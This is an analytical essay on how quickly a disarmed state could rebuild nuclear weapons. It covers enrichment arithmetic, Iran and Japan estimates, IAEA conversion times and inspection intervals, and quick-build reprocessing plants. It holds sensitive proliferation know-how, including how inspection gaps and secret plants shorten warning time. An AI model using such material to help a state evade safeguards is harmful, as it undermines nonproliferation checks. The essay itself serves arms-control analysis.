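# Estimating How Fast a Disarmed State Could Rebuild Nuclear Weapons, and What a Similar Measure for Frontier AI Would Need

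## What breakout time measures in a state that has disarmed

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make nuclear weapons once it had decided to. Analysts usually estimate it for states that have never had the bomb, especially Iran, but it matters at least as much for a state that has given its weapons up. Dismantling the warheads does not by itself get rid of the reactors, the fuel plants, the nuclear material or the people who made them. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010) that anyone judging whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable needs to know whether disarmed states could rearm in "five days, five weeks, five months, or five years".

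The longest of those answers is 365 times the shortest, and published estimates for Japan alone span much of that range. An agreement to stop training the most capable AI systems would raise a similar problem, because the engineers and much of the hardware would remain.

### Material, weapons and inspectors

A nuclear explosive needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Uranium below 20 per cent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), the usual fuel of power reactors. At 20 per cent or more it is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and a plant's yearly SWU capacity limits how fast it can produce LEU or HEU. Plutonium builds up in a reactor's fuel as the reactor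 runs, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the spent fuel. A state that has neither an enrichment plant nor a large reactor with reprocessing cannot make its own weapon, even if it has the scientific expertise.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, defines a "significant quantity" as the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could build a first weapon. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), or 8 kg of plutonium.

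The remaining work is weaponisation, which a team under the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter divided into four jobs in 1977. Sagan lists them as turning the material into metal, designing a weapon, fabricating it, and preparing and carrying out a test. (The IAEA publishes its own "conversion times" for the step into metal components.) Wohlstetter's team thought that nine countries with ready access to fissile material, including Japan and South Africa, could finish all four jobs within a year if they worked on them in parallel. Countries that had a reactor but no reprocessing plant to separate plutonium would need four years, and countries with nothing at all would need six or more. These figures are rough approximations from American experience, as the team itself said. The difference between one year and four comes entirely from the missing reprocessing plant, so on these figures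 a country that already has the material avoids most of the wait.

That is why the IAEA monitors the material. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (Perkovich and Acton, 2009) describes the purpose of the agency's safeguards as ensuring that states do not use civilian nuclear facilities for military purposes. Inspectors keep accounts of the material and use seals and other containment measures to make sure that none leaves a plant unrecorded. The Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement, gives them better means of looking for undeclared plants.

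Both kinds of check have limits. So much plutonium passes through Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho that, given unavoidable measurement errors, the accounts cannot keep track of it all. Inspectors there have to rely heavily on containment, which Perkovich and Acton note has drawn much criticism. Inspectors can also notice and report a government taking material out of its own plant, but they cannot physically stop it.

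### What a disarmed state still has

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and dismantled them in the 1990s. According to Sagan, it still had between 450 and 600 kg of HEU under IAEA safeguards in 2002. Even if all of it were enriched to only 20 per cent, the minimum for HEU, 450 kg would contain 90 kg of uranium-235, more than three significant quantities. At weapons grade, the same 450 kg would contain about sixteen.

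A disarmed state may also keep power and research reactors, enrichment or reprocessing plants, the engineers and machinists who did the work, and records of what they did. A first-time builder has to construct the plants and find out by trial which steps are hard, but a state that has built weapons before knows that at least one design worked and roughly which steps were difficult. It can also consult the people who solved those problems, if they are still alive and willing. This advantage can fade as people retire and plants close or switch to other work, and a disarmament agreement might require the state to destroy its records or ship the material abroad. As a result, two states that disarmed in the same year could have very different breakout times twenty years later.

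Some well-known rankings of states by nuclear capability miss all this. A data set that Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published in 2007 rated South Africa as lacking the full capability to build nuclear weapons, on the grounds that it had too few chemical engineers and too little capacity to make nitric acid. Sagan reasonably finds this result bizarre. He attributes it to confusing nuclear self-sufficiency with nuclear latency. Self-sufficiency is a state's ability to carry out a long weapons programme without foreign help at any stage, while latency is how quickly it could make a weapon from its present technical position. No state has been fully self-sufficient. Even the United States had scientists from allied countries, and the Soviet Union had spies. A disarmed state with a store of HEU and a weak chemical industry would score badly on self-sufficiency but could still be very close to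 a bomb.

Perkovich and Acton argue that detecting rearmament would require every state with reactors, enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or even uranium reserves to accept more intrusive inspection than it does today. They argue that the nuclear-armed states will not give up their arsenals unless they are confident that nobody else can secretly acquire one.

### Start line, finish line, effort

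An estimate of breakout time is meaningless without a known starting point. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to make nuclear weapons, and that "if they have the required fissile material", only their good intentions stood in the way. A year later Greenpeace cited him for the claim that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months. Greenpeace omitted the condition about fissile material, which most of those countries would have needed several years to meet. Sagan collects similar misquotations from diplomats, scholars and campaigners.

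A breakout estimate also needs a carefully defined endpoint. Analysts of Iran often choose the point at which it would have enough material for one weapon. Other possible endpoints are a first device, a warhead small enough for a missile, or an arsenal that a state could deliver and expect to survive an attack. These can be years apart. Michiru Nishida (2025), in *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan*, argues that forces that can reliably deter an enemy take far longer to build than the bombs do, because the delivery systems have to survive a first strike and a state would need several kinds of them.

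Breakout time also depends on how hard a state tries. In 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues modelled a first uranium-weapon project in an imaginary country and estimated that it would take about 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks as a crash programme, a difference of a year and a half. Effort depends on politics as well as money. In the 1960s, Gamal Abdel Nasser gave Egypt's weapons programme a low priority partly because the man in charge of it was an ally of his chief rival. Sagan concludes that a general measure of latency is probably an illusion, because states that start from the same technical threshold will take different lengths of time.

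This may be too pessimistic. It rules out a single number for how "latent" a state is, but not conditional estimates with a stated starting point, end point and level of effort.

### Two figures for Japan

Japan has never built nuclear weapons, so it lacks the experience that a disarmed state would have. In other respects it is a good stand-in for one, with reactors, enrichment and reprocessing technology, a large stock of plutonium and a strong engineering base. Outsiders have often said that Japan could build a bomb in six months to a year, while an internal government study reportedly estimated three to five years. Neither estimate is very reliable as it stands.

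The six-month estimate for Japan, which people were still repeating in the 2000s, has little evidence behind it. In *N Minus Six Months* (Arms Control Wonk, 2007), Jeffrey Lewis looked for the origin of the claim. The earliest scholarly reference he found was a remark by an unnamed Japanese strategic thinker, who told the writer Richard Halloran that Japan was "N minus six months". Halloran dated the conversations to 1976, 1990 and 1991 and mentioned the figure only in passing. A careful study by John Endicott in the 1970s had suggested a much longer time.

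The longer figure became public on 25 December 2006, when the *Sankei Shimbun*, a conservative daily, described a document by government experts. The Jerusalem Post's *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead* reported that the government's chief spokesman denied any such document existed. According to the *Sankei* summary, roughly translated in Lewis's *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (2006), a trial version of a miniaturised warhead would take at least three to five years and cost 200 to 300 billion yen. The experts thought it unrealistic to expand the enrichment plants and impossible to use spent fuel from Japan's ordinary power reactors. They thought the quickest way was to get plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor, which Japan would first have to build, according to Reuters' *Nuclear warhead would take Japan 3-5 yrs* (2006).

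Sagan's account of the study differs on two details. He refers to a breeder reactor, and he places the study after North Korea's nuclear test of October 2006, whereas AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006) says the experts finished in September.

The estimate therefore starts from a reactor that does not yet exist, which explains much of the gap. Jane Vaynman, in Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006), doubted the six months but also found it odd that a country with plenty of fissile material would need up to five years for a prototype, when the United States and the Soviet Union each took about four from scratch. The experts seem to have thought that Japan's material was the wrong kind. The IAEA takes such material more seriously, since its 8 kg figure also covers plutonium from power reactors. One reader of Lewis's blog who knew the Japanese press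 suspected that officials had leaked the document on purpose, to put pressure on China over North Korea. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the figure as a disinterested engineering estimate.

Newer estimates still differ. In August 2025, Reuters' *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* quoted a senior lawmaker as saying that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in as little as six months. The same article quoted Jennifer Kavanagh, a military analyst in Washington, who thought Japan could have a device small enough to fit on a missile within a couple of years. They may both be right, because the first estimate is for any nuclear weapon and the second is for a missile warhead. That December, the South China Morning Post (2025) reported that some Chinese nuclear experts put the time at under three years. In October 2026, Dai Huaicheng, secretary general of the China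 Arms Control and Disarmament Association, put it at a few weeks, according to *«Надо покрутить отвёртку»* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Life.ru.

Dai pointed to Japan's plutonium stock. Citing Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, he put it at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, according to 1news.az's *Beijing sounds the alarm over Tokyo's nuclear potential*. Of that, 34.5 tonnes were abroad, where Japan could not get them quickly. The 9.9 tonnes at home still come to more than 1,200 significant quantities, so a lack of plutonium would not delay Japan, but the rest of the work might. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Timothée Albessard, 2026) finds that Japan has not fully mastered several technologies that a weapon needs. Dai was also accusing the Japanese government of building up its nuclear potential, so his estimate of a few weeks deserves less weight than one from someone with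 no stake in the dispute.

### Detect, decide, act

Suppose one had a good estimate for a disarmed state. Whether twelve months is a long time or a short one depends on what other governments can do in twelve months. For the number to offer any safety, it has to pass a simple test:

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Detection ends when other governments have evidence they believe. Deciding includes arguing over whether the evidence is good enough and who should respond. Acting lasts until the response works. That response could be sanctions that change the rebuilding government's mind, an attack on the plants, or, under weaponless deterrence, other disarmed states rebuilding their own weapons.

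In an invented example, a disarmed state needs 12 months from its decision to rebuild to its first device. Inspectors notice after 2 months, governments take 3 more to agree on a response, and the response takes another 4 to work. The response therefore succeeds after 9 months, 3 months before the device would be finished. The response window, the time between detection and completion of the device, is 10 months, of which governments need 7.

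This is breakout in the strict sense, an open or quickly detected attempt to build a weapon using plants and material that inspectors already know about. A state might even announce it, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires ninety days' notice of withdrawal. Sneak-out is the same effort at hidden sites. If detection comes in month 8 and everything else in the example stays the same, the response window shrinks to 4 months. Governments still need 7, so the state has its device 3 months before the response can work, even though the breakout time has not changed. To pass the test with detection that late, the breakout time would have to be more than 15 months.

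Changing the endpoint of the measurement can mislead in the same way. If the state in the open case has enough material for one weapon by month 4, and can then move it to a secret location, governments may have only 2 months in which they know where to direct their response. An analyst will call this state safe if they measure to the first device, but not if they measure to the material.

Detecting a Japanese weapons programme looks relatively easy. Albessard finds it inconceivable that Beijing, Pyongyang or Moscow would fail to notice one or to retaliate, and Nishida thinks the IAEA would very probably detect one while Japan was still producing material or preparing a test. But even with early detection, the result depends on how long Japan would need to finish. If governments needed the same 9 months in all, Japan would fail the test if it could finish in six months, but would pass with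 27 months to spare if it needed three years.

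## Estimates from enrichment capacity

The published figures for Japan are hard to compare because few of the people who gave them explained how they reached them. For uranium, at least part of the estimate is ordinary arithmetic. If analysts know a state's enrichment capacity and what uranium it can feed in, they can calculate how long the state would need to produce the material for a weapon. This is only one component of the time needed to build the weapon.

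### Calculating the work

An enrichment plant splits its uranium feed into a product with a larger share of uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with a smaller share. The calculation starts with assumptions about all three. In this example, the goal is one significant quantity of HEU, which is 27.8 kg of product at 90 per cent enrichment. The feed is natural uranium, with 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and the tails contain 0.3 per cent.

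The uranium-235 that enters the plant has to leave it in one stream or the other, which fixes the amount of feed:

feed = product × (product share − tails share) / (feed share − tails share)

With these numbers the plant needs about 6,060 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 6,035 kg of tails.

The next step is to find the work. Engineers give each stream a value per kilogram that depends only on x, its share of uranium-235:

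V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The function is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material becomes purer in either of them. It comes to 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for natural uranium. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

That is 49 + 34,828 − 29,517, or about 5,400 SWU. Dividing this by the plant's SWU per day gives the time, so a plant that does 40 SWU a day would take about four and a half months.

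The choice of tails affects the breakout time. A state in a hurry, with plenty of natural uranium, could leave more uranium-235 in the tails, at 0.4 per cent. It would then use about 8,000 kg of feed but only about 4,700 SWU, which saves an eighth of the time. Two analysts who agree about the plant can therefore publish different breakout times because they assume different tails.

### Most of the work comes early

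The feed matters much more. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, estimated how long Iran would need to produce enough material for five weapons at secret plants of various sizes. It assumed 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent per weapon, which is less than a significant quantity, and tails of 0.3 per cent.

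| Feed | Uranium needed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Days with 3,132 centrifuges | Days with 1,566 | Days with 1,044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,464 | 496 | 992 | 1,535 |
| LEU, up to 5% | 2,136 | 5,987 | 153 | 305 | 473 |
| HEU, up to 60% | 167 | 561 | 15 | 29 | 45 |

Most of the work of enriching uranium from 0.7 to 90 per cent is done at low enrichment levels. A state that starts with 5 per cent LEU has only about 31 per cent of the work left. By the same formula, about 90 per cent of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 per cent enrichment, and 97 per cent by 60 per cent.

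The reason is that the amount of material shrinks as enrichment rises. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, and the machines have to remove nearly all of it. They remove most of it in the first stretch, when they are processing more than 22 tonnes. Only about 2 tonnes remain at 5 per cent enrichment, and 167 kg at 60 per cent, so the last stretch is quick even though the percentage rises a long way.

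A state with a stock of reactor fuel therefore starts with part of the enrichment work already done. The 20 per cent line between LEU and HEU is useful for law and for inspectors, but it is a poor guide to how long a state would need to reach weapons-grade uranium, since the state can do about nine-tenths of the work without crossing it.

Iran Watch calls its enrichment times theoretical minimums. They leave out the time needed to build the plant and install the centrifuges, which for a hidden site could take longer than the enrichment. They also assume the centrifuges run as expected from the first day.

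### A disarmed state with a commercial plant

A disarmed state might have kept a commercial enrichment plant with a capacity of 3 million SWU a year, or about 8,200 a day, which is not unusual for a large plant. On paper, it would produce one significant quantity from natural uranium in about sixteen hours, and from 5 per cent LEU in under five hours. Even if its true capacity were a tenth of that, producing one significant quantity from natural uranium would still take less than a week.

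For such a state, the breakout time depends on steps other than the enrichment work. The plant is set up to make reactor fuel, and its operators would have to reconfigure it before it could produce weapons-grade uranium in quantity. They would also need different safety equipment and procedures, because amounts of uranium that are harmless at low enrichment can start an accidental chain reaction at high enrichment. The state would then have to convert the uranium to metal and complete the rest of weaponisation. The SWU formula does not cover the time any of these steps takes, so an analyst who quotes "sixteen hours" as the breakout time of an industrial state has measured only the enrichment work, which hardly affects the total.

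By this formula, a state starting from natural uranium would need at least a year to produce one significant quantity only if its enrichment capacity were no more than about 5,400 SWU a year. Fueling one large power reactor takes roughly 100,000 SWU a year. A state that enriches the fuel for even one such reactor could therefore produce a significant quantity in less than a year, however closely inspectors watch it.

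A secret enrichment plant could be small. The largest one in Iran Watch's estimates has a capacity of about 14,300 SWU a year, less than half a per cent of the capacity of the commercial plant in the example. Its centrifuges would fit into an area about twice the size of an ice hockey rink. If the state could also take some LEU from its fuel stores, the secret plant could finish the enrichment in a few months, though inspectors might notice the missing LEU.

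### Arguing over the machines

For many years, Iran's enrichment plants were small enough that the SWU calculation mattered. Iran has never built a nuclear weapon, but according to official US assessments it had a weapons programme, which it halted in late 2003, so it resembles a disarmed state more closely than Japan does. Some experts and the Israeli government think Iran secretly kept important parts of that programme.

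The least reliable number in the early estimates was the output of each centrifuge. In 2009 Western governments revealed a plant that Iran had been building in secret at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Two research groups in Washington, the Institute for Science and International Security and the Federation of American Scientists, argued into 2010 about how quickly it could produce material for a bomb. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka, at the Federation, calculated the average output per centrifuge from IAEA reports on Iran's existing plant at Natanz and concluded that the machines performed poorly. David Albright's Institute thought that this average understated what the same machines could do in a new plant, because Iran was still learning to run Natanz.

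The two groups differed over each machine's output, not the formula. A plant with 3,000 machines needs about three and a half years to make one significant quantity from natural uranium if each machine does 0.5 SWU a year, but less than two years if each does 1 SWU. These outputs are round numbers for illustration, not the groups' estimates. Iran Watch, using production data from Natanz up to 2016, later put the average for this first-generation machine, the IR-1, at about 0.8 SWU a year.

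Both ways of estimating are reasonable. Past output is the better guide to what a plant will probably produce next month, but a government worried that another state might rush to build a bomb may care more about what the machines could produce if the operators got better at running them, as operators usually do.

### The one-year target

The 2015 nuclear deal (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action) turned the calculation into a negotiating goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the restrictions were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade HEU for one weapon using its declared plants. Some proposals for AI agreements have since borrowed this target.

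Two of the deal's limits largely determined how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Iran could enrich with only 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, and it could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to 3.67 per cent. The centrifuges provide about 4,050 SWU a year, at 0.8 SWU each. One significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU, but the permitted stock, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, already accounts for about 940 SWU of that. The centrifuges would need about thirteen months to supply the remaining 4,400 SWU or so. This rough calculation gives nearly the same result as the US government's, which was certainly more detailed.

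Neither limit would have been enough by itself. With the same number of centrifuges but 1,100 kg of the gas at 3.67 per cent, Iran could have reached a significant quantity in less than six months. The type of centrifuge mattered too. According to Iran Watch, the more advanced IR-6 produces 6.6 SWU a year, so about 610 of them would match the output of the 5,060 permitted machines.

Critics objected to setting the threshold at one bomb's worth of material. Walsh (2014), in *A misconception that could scuttle nuclear talks with Iran*, pointed out that a country which used its only bomb's worth in a test would have no bomb left. He suggested that a threshold of two would make more sense and would double the breakout time. Under the limits of the deal, it would have slightly more than doubled the time, because the stock of LEU would help only with the first weapon and the second would take another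 sixteen months. Walsh also noted that the figures discussed in Washington left out weaponisation, for which US and Israeli officials allowed an extra year, and that only North Korea had ever broken out in this way.

A more serious objection is that the one-year figure assumed Iran would use its declared plants, while the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout time had been "a useful metric" for organising the talks on enrichment and for "selling it politically". Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, described the year as time for an international response. A figure for declared plants is still useful for that purpose, but it does not cover sneak-out using secret plants.

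### From a year to a week

The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. In March 2022 a State Department official said that Iran would need as little as one week to produce enough weapons-grade HEU for one weapon. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the time at "probably less than one week".

The arithmetic is consistent with these figures. Iran Watch counted about 10,700 advanced centrifuges running just before the strikes. At the output per machine it assumed, they could do about 135 SWU a day. Producing one significant quantity from Iran's uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent takes about 156 SWU, so enrichment alone would have taken little more than a day. The official estimates presumably also allowed for preparation and delay. Starting from natural uranium, the same machines would have needed about forty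 days, which gives an idea of how much of the fall came from the stockpile and how much from the new machines.

Walsh's point about a second bomb also mattered little by then. There was so much uranium already enriched to 60 per cent that enriching enough for a second weapon would have taken only another day or so.

The number of weapons Iran could have made from its enriched uranium depends on how a weapon's worth is defined. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives an estimated stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025. The agency considers this enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran Watch calculated twelve from a slightly smaller stock of 408.6 kg. Most of the difference arises because the IAEA counts in significant quantities, while Iran Watch assumes 20 kg of weapons-grade uranium per weapon.

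State Department officials expected that returning to the deal would lengthen the time to material but not restore the full year, because Iran had learned to operate better centrifuges. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, similarly argued in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines for a dash. A state keeps this experience even if it dismantles its modern centrifuges, so an estimate for a disarmed state that counted only its remaining machines would miss this advantage.

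### Time to a weapon

The estimated time to a weapon changed much less over the same years. When the deal was concluded, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need about a year for the steps other than producing fissile material. They assumed that Iran could work on these steps during the year it would need to enrich the uranium, so the total was also about one year. In April 2022, when the time to material was down to a week, a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that weaponisation would still take about a year. This was the intelligence agencies' view of the fastest reasonable path, given the knowledge they believed Iran still lacked.

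So the number that dominated the public debate fell by a factor of about fifty, and the official estimate of the time to a weapon hardly changed. When two jobs run side by side, the slower one sets the finishing date, and speeding up the other does not help. (Models of the whole project work this out for many jobs at once.)

The fall still mattered, because Iran could have moved its weapons-grade uranium out of sight after about a week. It could then have done the remaining work in small laboratories, which are much harder to find than an enrichment plant.

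Later estimates of the time to a weapon were shorter. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the senior US military officer, told Congress that building a weapon would take Iran several months, without stating his assumptions. In mid-2024 US intelligence dropped its long-standing statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device. The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report from May 2026, cites unnamed sources who say that before the June 2025 strikes the agencies expected Iran to need around three to six months to produce the material and build the bomb. Other estimates ranged from a few months to two years. These estimates vary much more than those from the SWU calculation because they depend on judgements about designs, skills and secret work that outsiders cannot measure.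 IAEA reports, for instance, indicate that Iran did not have a workable weapon design.

### After the strikes

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. US intelligence then raised its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon to between nine months and a year, according to the same sources. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026, and two months into it the estimate had not changed. The US attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily reach. Brewer told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably deep underground.

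The attack wrecked three plants and added perhaps six months to Iran's timeline, which is roughly what one would expect given that most of the work of enrichment comes in the early stages. The bombing destroyed capacity but did not undo the work already done on the uranium. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran can recover the 60 per cent stock and set up 3,132 centrifuges somewhere, it could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in 15 days. The same plant would need 153 days starting from the 5 per cent stock, and 496 days from natural uranium. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* therefore says that removing or neutralising the 60 per cent uranium could change how quickly Iran could build a weapon, but warns that this might take ground operations at several sites.

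Officials still quote both kinds of number. In May 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that Iran could turn its stock into weapons-grade material "in a small number of weeks", as reported in JNS's *Iran ‘frighteningly close’ to weapons-grade uranium, US energy secretary says*. He added that a weapon would need further steps, so his figure does not contradict the intelligence agencies' estimate of nine months or more. His figure holds only if Iran can get at the uranium and has centrifuges ready to process it.

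There is not much evidence that Iran has tried. Its foreign minister said in March 2026 that the uranium was "under the rubble" and that there was no plan to recover it. The US director of national intelligence testified that month that Iran had not resumed enrichment. The Arms Control Association found nothing to suggest that Iran had been digging up the 60 per cent stock before the February strikes. However, the IAEA had seen regular traffic in satellite pictures of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of that stock. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to the newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat* (2026).

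The killing of senior Iranian nuclear scientists is harder to include in these estimates. Albright, whose Institute had argued for the higher figures in 2009, told Reuters that the deaths made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He may be right, but it is impossible to tell from the unnamed officials' range of nine months to a year how much weight the agencies put on this.

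### The calculation without inspectors

To use the SWU formula on a real country, an analyst needs to know its stock of uranium, its number of centrifuges and how well they run. For Iran, IAEA inspectors used to supply most of this, and before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and soon withdrew its staff. By June 2026 it reported that it could give no information on the current size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched uranium. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it had lost access to the workshops that make them. Iran Watch points out that if the number of advanced centrifuges Iran built after that date was just 10 per cent higher than the number it installed, it would have over 1,300 in storage.

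Little had improved by late 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor in early June and again on 12–15 September, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), but Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites. Grossi told member states on 13 November that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the agency's growing worry about the plant. The Congressional Research Service called the status of the whole programme unclear in an October update.

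With inputs this uncertain, the formula hardly gives an estimate at all. Iran Watch's range for a small arsenal's worth of material runs from less than a month, if the secret plant is already in place and most of the uranium is recovered, to several years if Iran can recover little or nothing. Before June 2025, analysts could argue about whether the time to material was two days or seven. They could estimate a disarmed state's breakout time with similar precision if it accepted thorough inspection. If it expelled its inspectors, outsiders would soon be unable to calculate that time, even if nothing at its plants had changed.

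Iran also provides some evidence on whether a year is long enough for others to respond. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. Diplomacy was much slower. The Board put off the next required step, a report to the UN Security Council, for more than a year. In September 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still calling for action in a statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026). An October entry in the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* judged the Security Council unlikely to act, because China and Russia opposed the IAEA's decision. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that on 19 November the same four governments were again urging Iran to let the inspectors back in.

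## Estimates from plutonium and leftover stocks

Iran's 60 per cent enriched uranium would still need a little more enrichment to reach weapons grade. A state that has weapons-grade HEU or separated plutonium in store can skip production, so the number of centrifuges or reprocessing plants it has kept makes little difference to how soon it could build its first weapon. It would still have to weaponise the material, beginning by converting it into metal components.

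One tonne of civil plutonium, a small amount for the nuclear industry, is 125 significant quantities. The centrifuges Iran was allowed to run under the 2015 deal would have needed more than 160 years to produce as many from natural uranium. A state with a tonne in storage could make weapons as fast as its workshops allowed and would be unlikely to run short of material for a long time.

### Conversion times and inspections

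The IAEA publishes estimates of how long conversion would take from different starting materials. The table sets them beside the agency's goals for how soon its inspectors should notice that material has gone missing. (Mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX, is reactor fuel that contains both plutonium and uranium.)

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
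| Unused compounds of plutonium or HEU, including fresh MOX fuel | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| LEU and natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals date from 1977, when an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed figures for the significant quantity and for the time allowed for detection. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) points out that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. The agency accepted them on that basis and later put them in its glossary.

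The IAEA's conversion times assume that the state already has all the workshops it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon. They also leave out the time needed to move the material to the workshop and assemble the device. A disarmed state that had demolished its workshops would need much longer, though it might need no more than the estimated time if it had secretly rebuilt them.

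Cochran checked the shortest estimate against history. He worked out from the dates of wartime shipments that Los Alamos took at most nine days to make the last uranium components for the Hiroshima bomb. He therefore finds 7 to 10 days reasonable for a state starting with metal today, but he thinks three weeks is too generous for a state starting with compounds.

Inspectors should look often enough to notice missing material before the state can finish turning it into components. The goals therefore call for checking separated plutonium and HEU every month, spent fuel every three months, and LEU once a year. According to Cochran, tight budgets and resistance from member states keep inspectors from visiting that often. The IAEA may also accept longer intervals in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. A disarmed state with a good record could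 therefore have fewer inspections than a state under suspicion that has far less plutonium.

Perkovich and Acton say the IAEA allows a month for a state to make a weapon from plutonium or HEU and a year from LEU, and that these figures "may well be significant overestimates". The IAEA's own conversion times support this view, since a month is three or four times as long as it allows for material already in metal form. Cochran found this mismatch puzzling. A year also looks long for LEU if the state has a commercial enrichment plant, which could do the enrichment step in hours. But the figures are too long only if the state has everything else ready, and a month is probably far too short if it still has to rebuild its workshops.

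Cochran's second complaint is harder to fix. Even if inspectors always met the one-month goal, the IAEA's staff would barely have time to write a report for their Board before the components were finished, let alone for the Security Council to act on it. More frequent visits would improve detection but wouldn't make governments respond faster.

### Reprocessing in a hurry

Many states with power reactors have spent fuel but no separated plutonium. The IAEA's estimate of one to three months for spent fuel assumes that the state already has a reprocessing plant. For a state without one, the estimate depends on how fast it could build a plant.

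A memorandum of 30 August 1977 from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory outlined a simple reprocessing plant that a state could have in operation four to six months after starting construction. The plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later. The memorandum caused some alarm because a commercial reprocessing plant takes years to build.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the claim the next year in *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978). GAO found that many states without nuclear weapons could build such a plant, or acquire the ability to, given unlimited time. Experts disagreed widely about whether a state could do it quickly, and GAO concluded that four to six months was "not highly probable" but credible under some circumstances. The government agencies involved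 thought that a state trying to build a plant secretly would run a substantial risk of detection. GAO had only limited access to the information behind this judgement, and it noted that detection methods also had limits.

Cochran also cites a study by Sandia, another American laboratory, which put the preparation time at about eight months with a staff of six technicians. The two laboratories' estimates are close enough to suggest a range of four to eight months for a capable state. But both come from paper studies that don't allow for the delays usual in large industrial projects, so GAO's cautious wording seems about right.

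As with enrichment at an industrial plant, running the equipment takes very little time compared with getting it ready. A state could build the reprocessing plant before it touched any spent fuel. Inspectors checking the fuel would find nothing missing while the plant was being built, and the state might have its first plutonium within weeks of removing some. An inspection every three months would probably come too late, so other governments would have to find the plant itself to get enough warning.

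A disarmed state that kept a working reprocessing plant would not need to build anything. Cochran argues that the state's conversion time should be the same for spent fuel as for separated plutonium, because the state could take plutonium that the plant had already separated.

### Civil stocks today

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, collects the declarations that governments send to the IAEA. IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) gives a total of about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium at the end of 2024, which is more than 47,000 significant quantities. Five countries own nearly all of it.

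| Owner | Plutonium declared as civil (tonnes) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 | 14,600 |
| France | 99.3 | 12,400 |
| Russia | 66.1 | 8,250 |
| United States | 49.4 | 6,200 |
| Japan | 44.4 | 5,550 |

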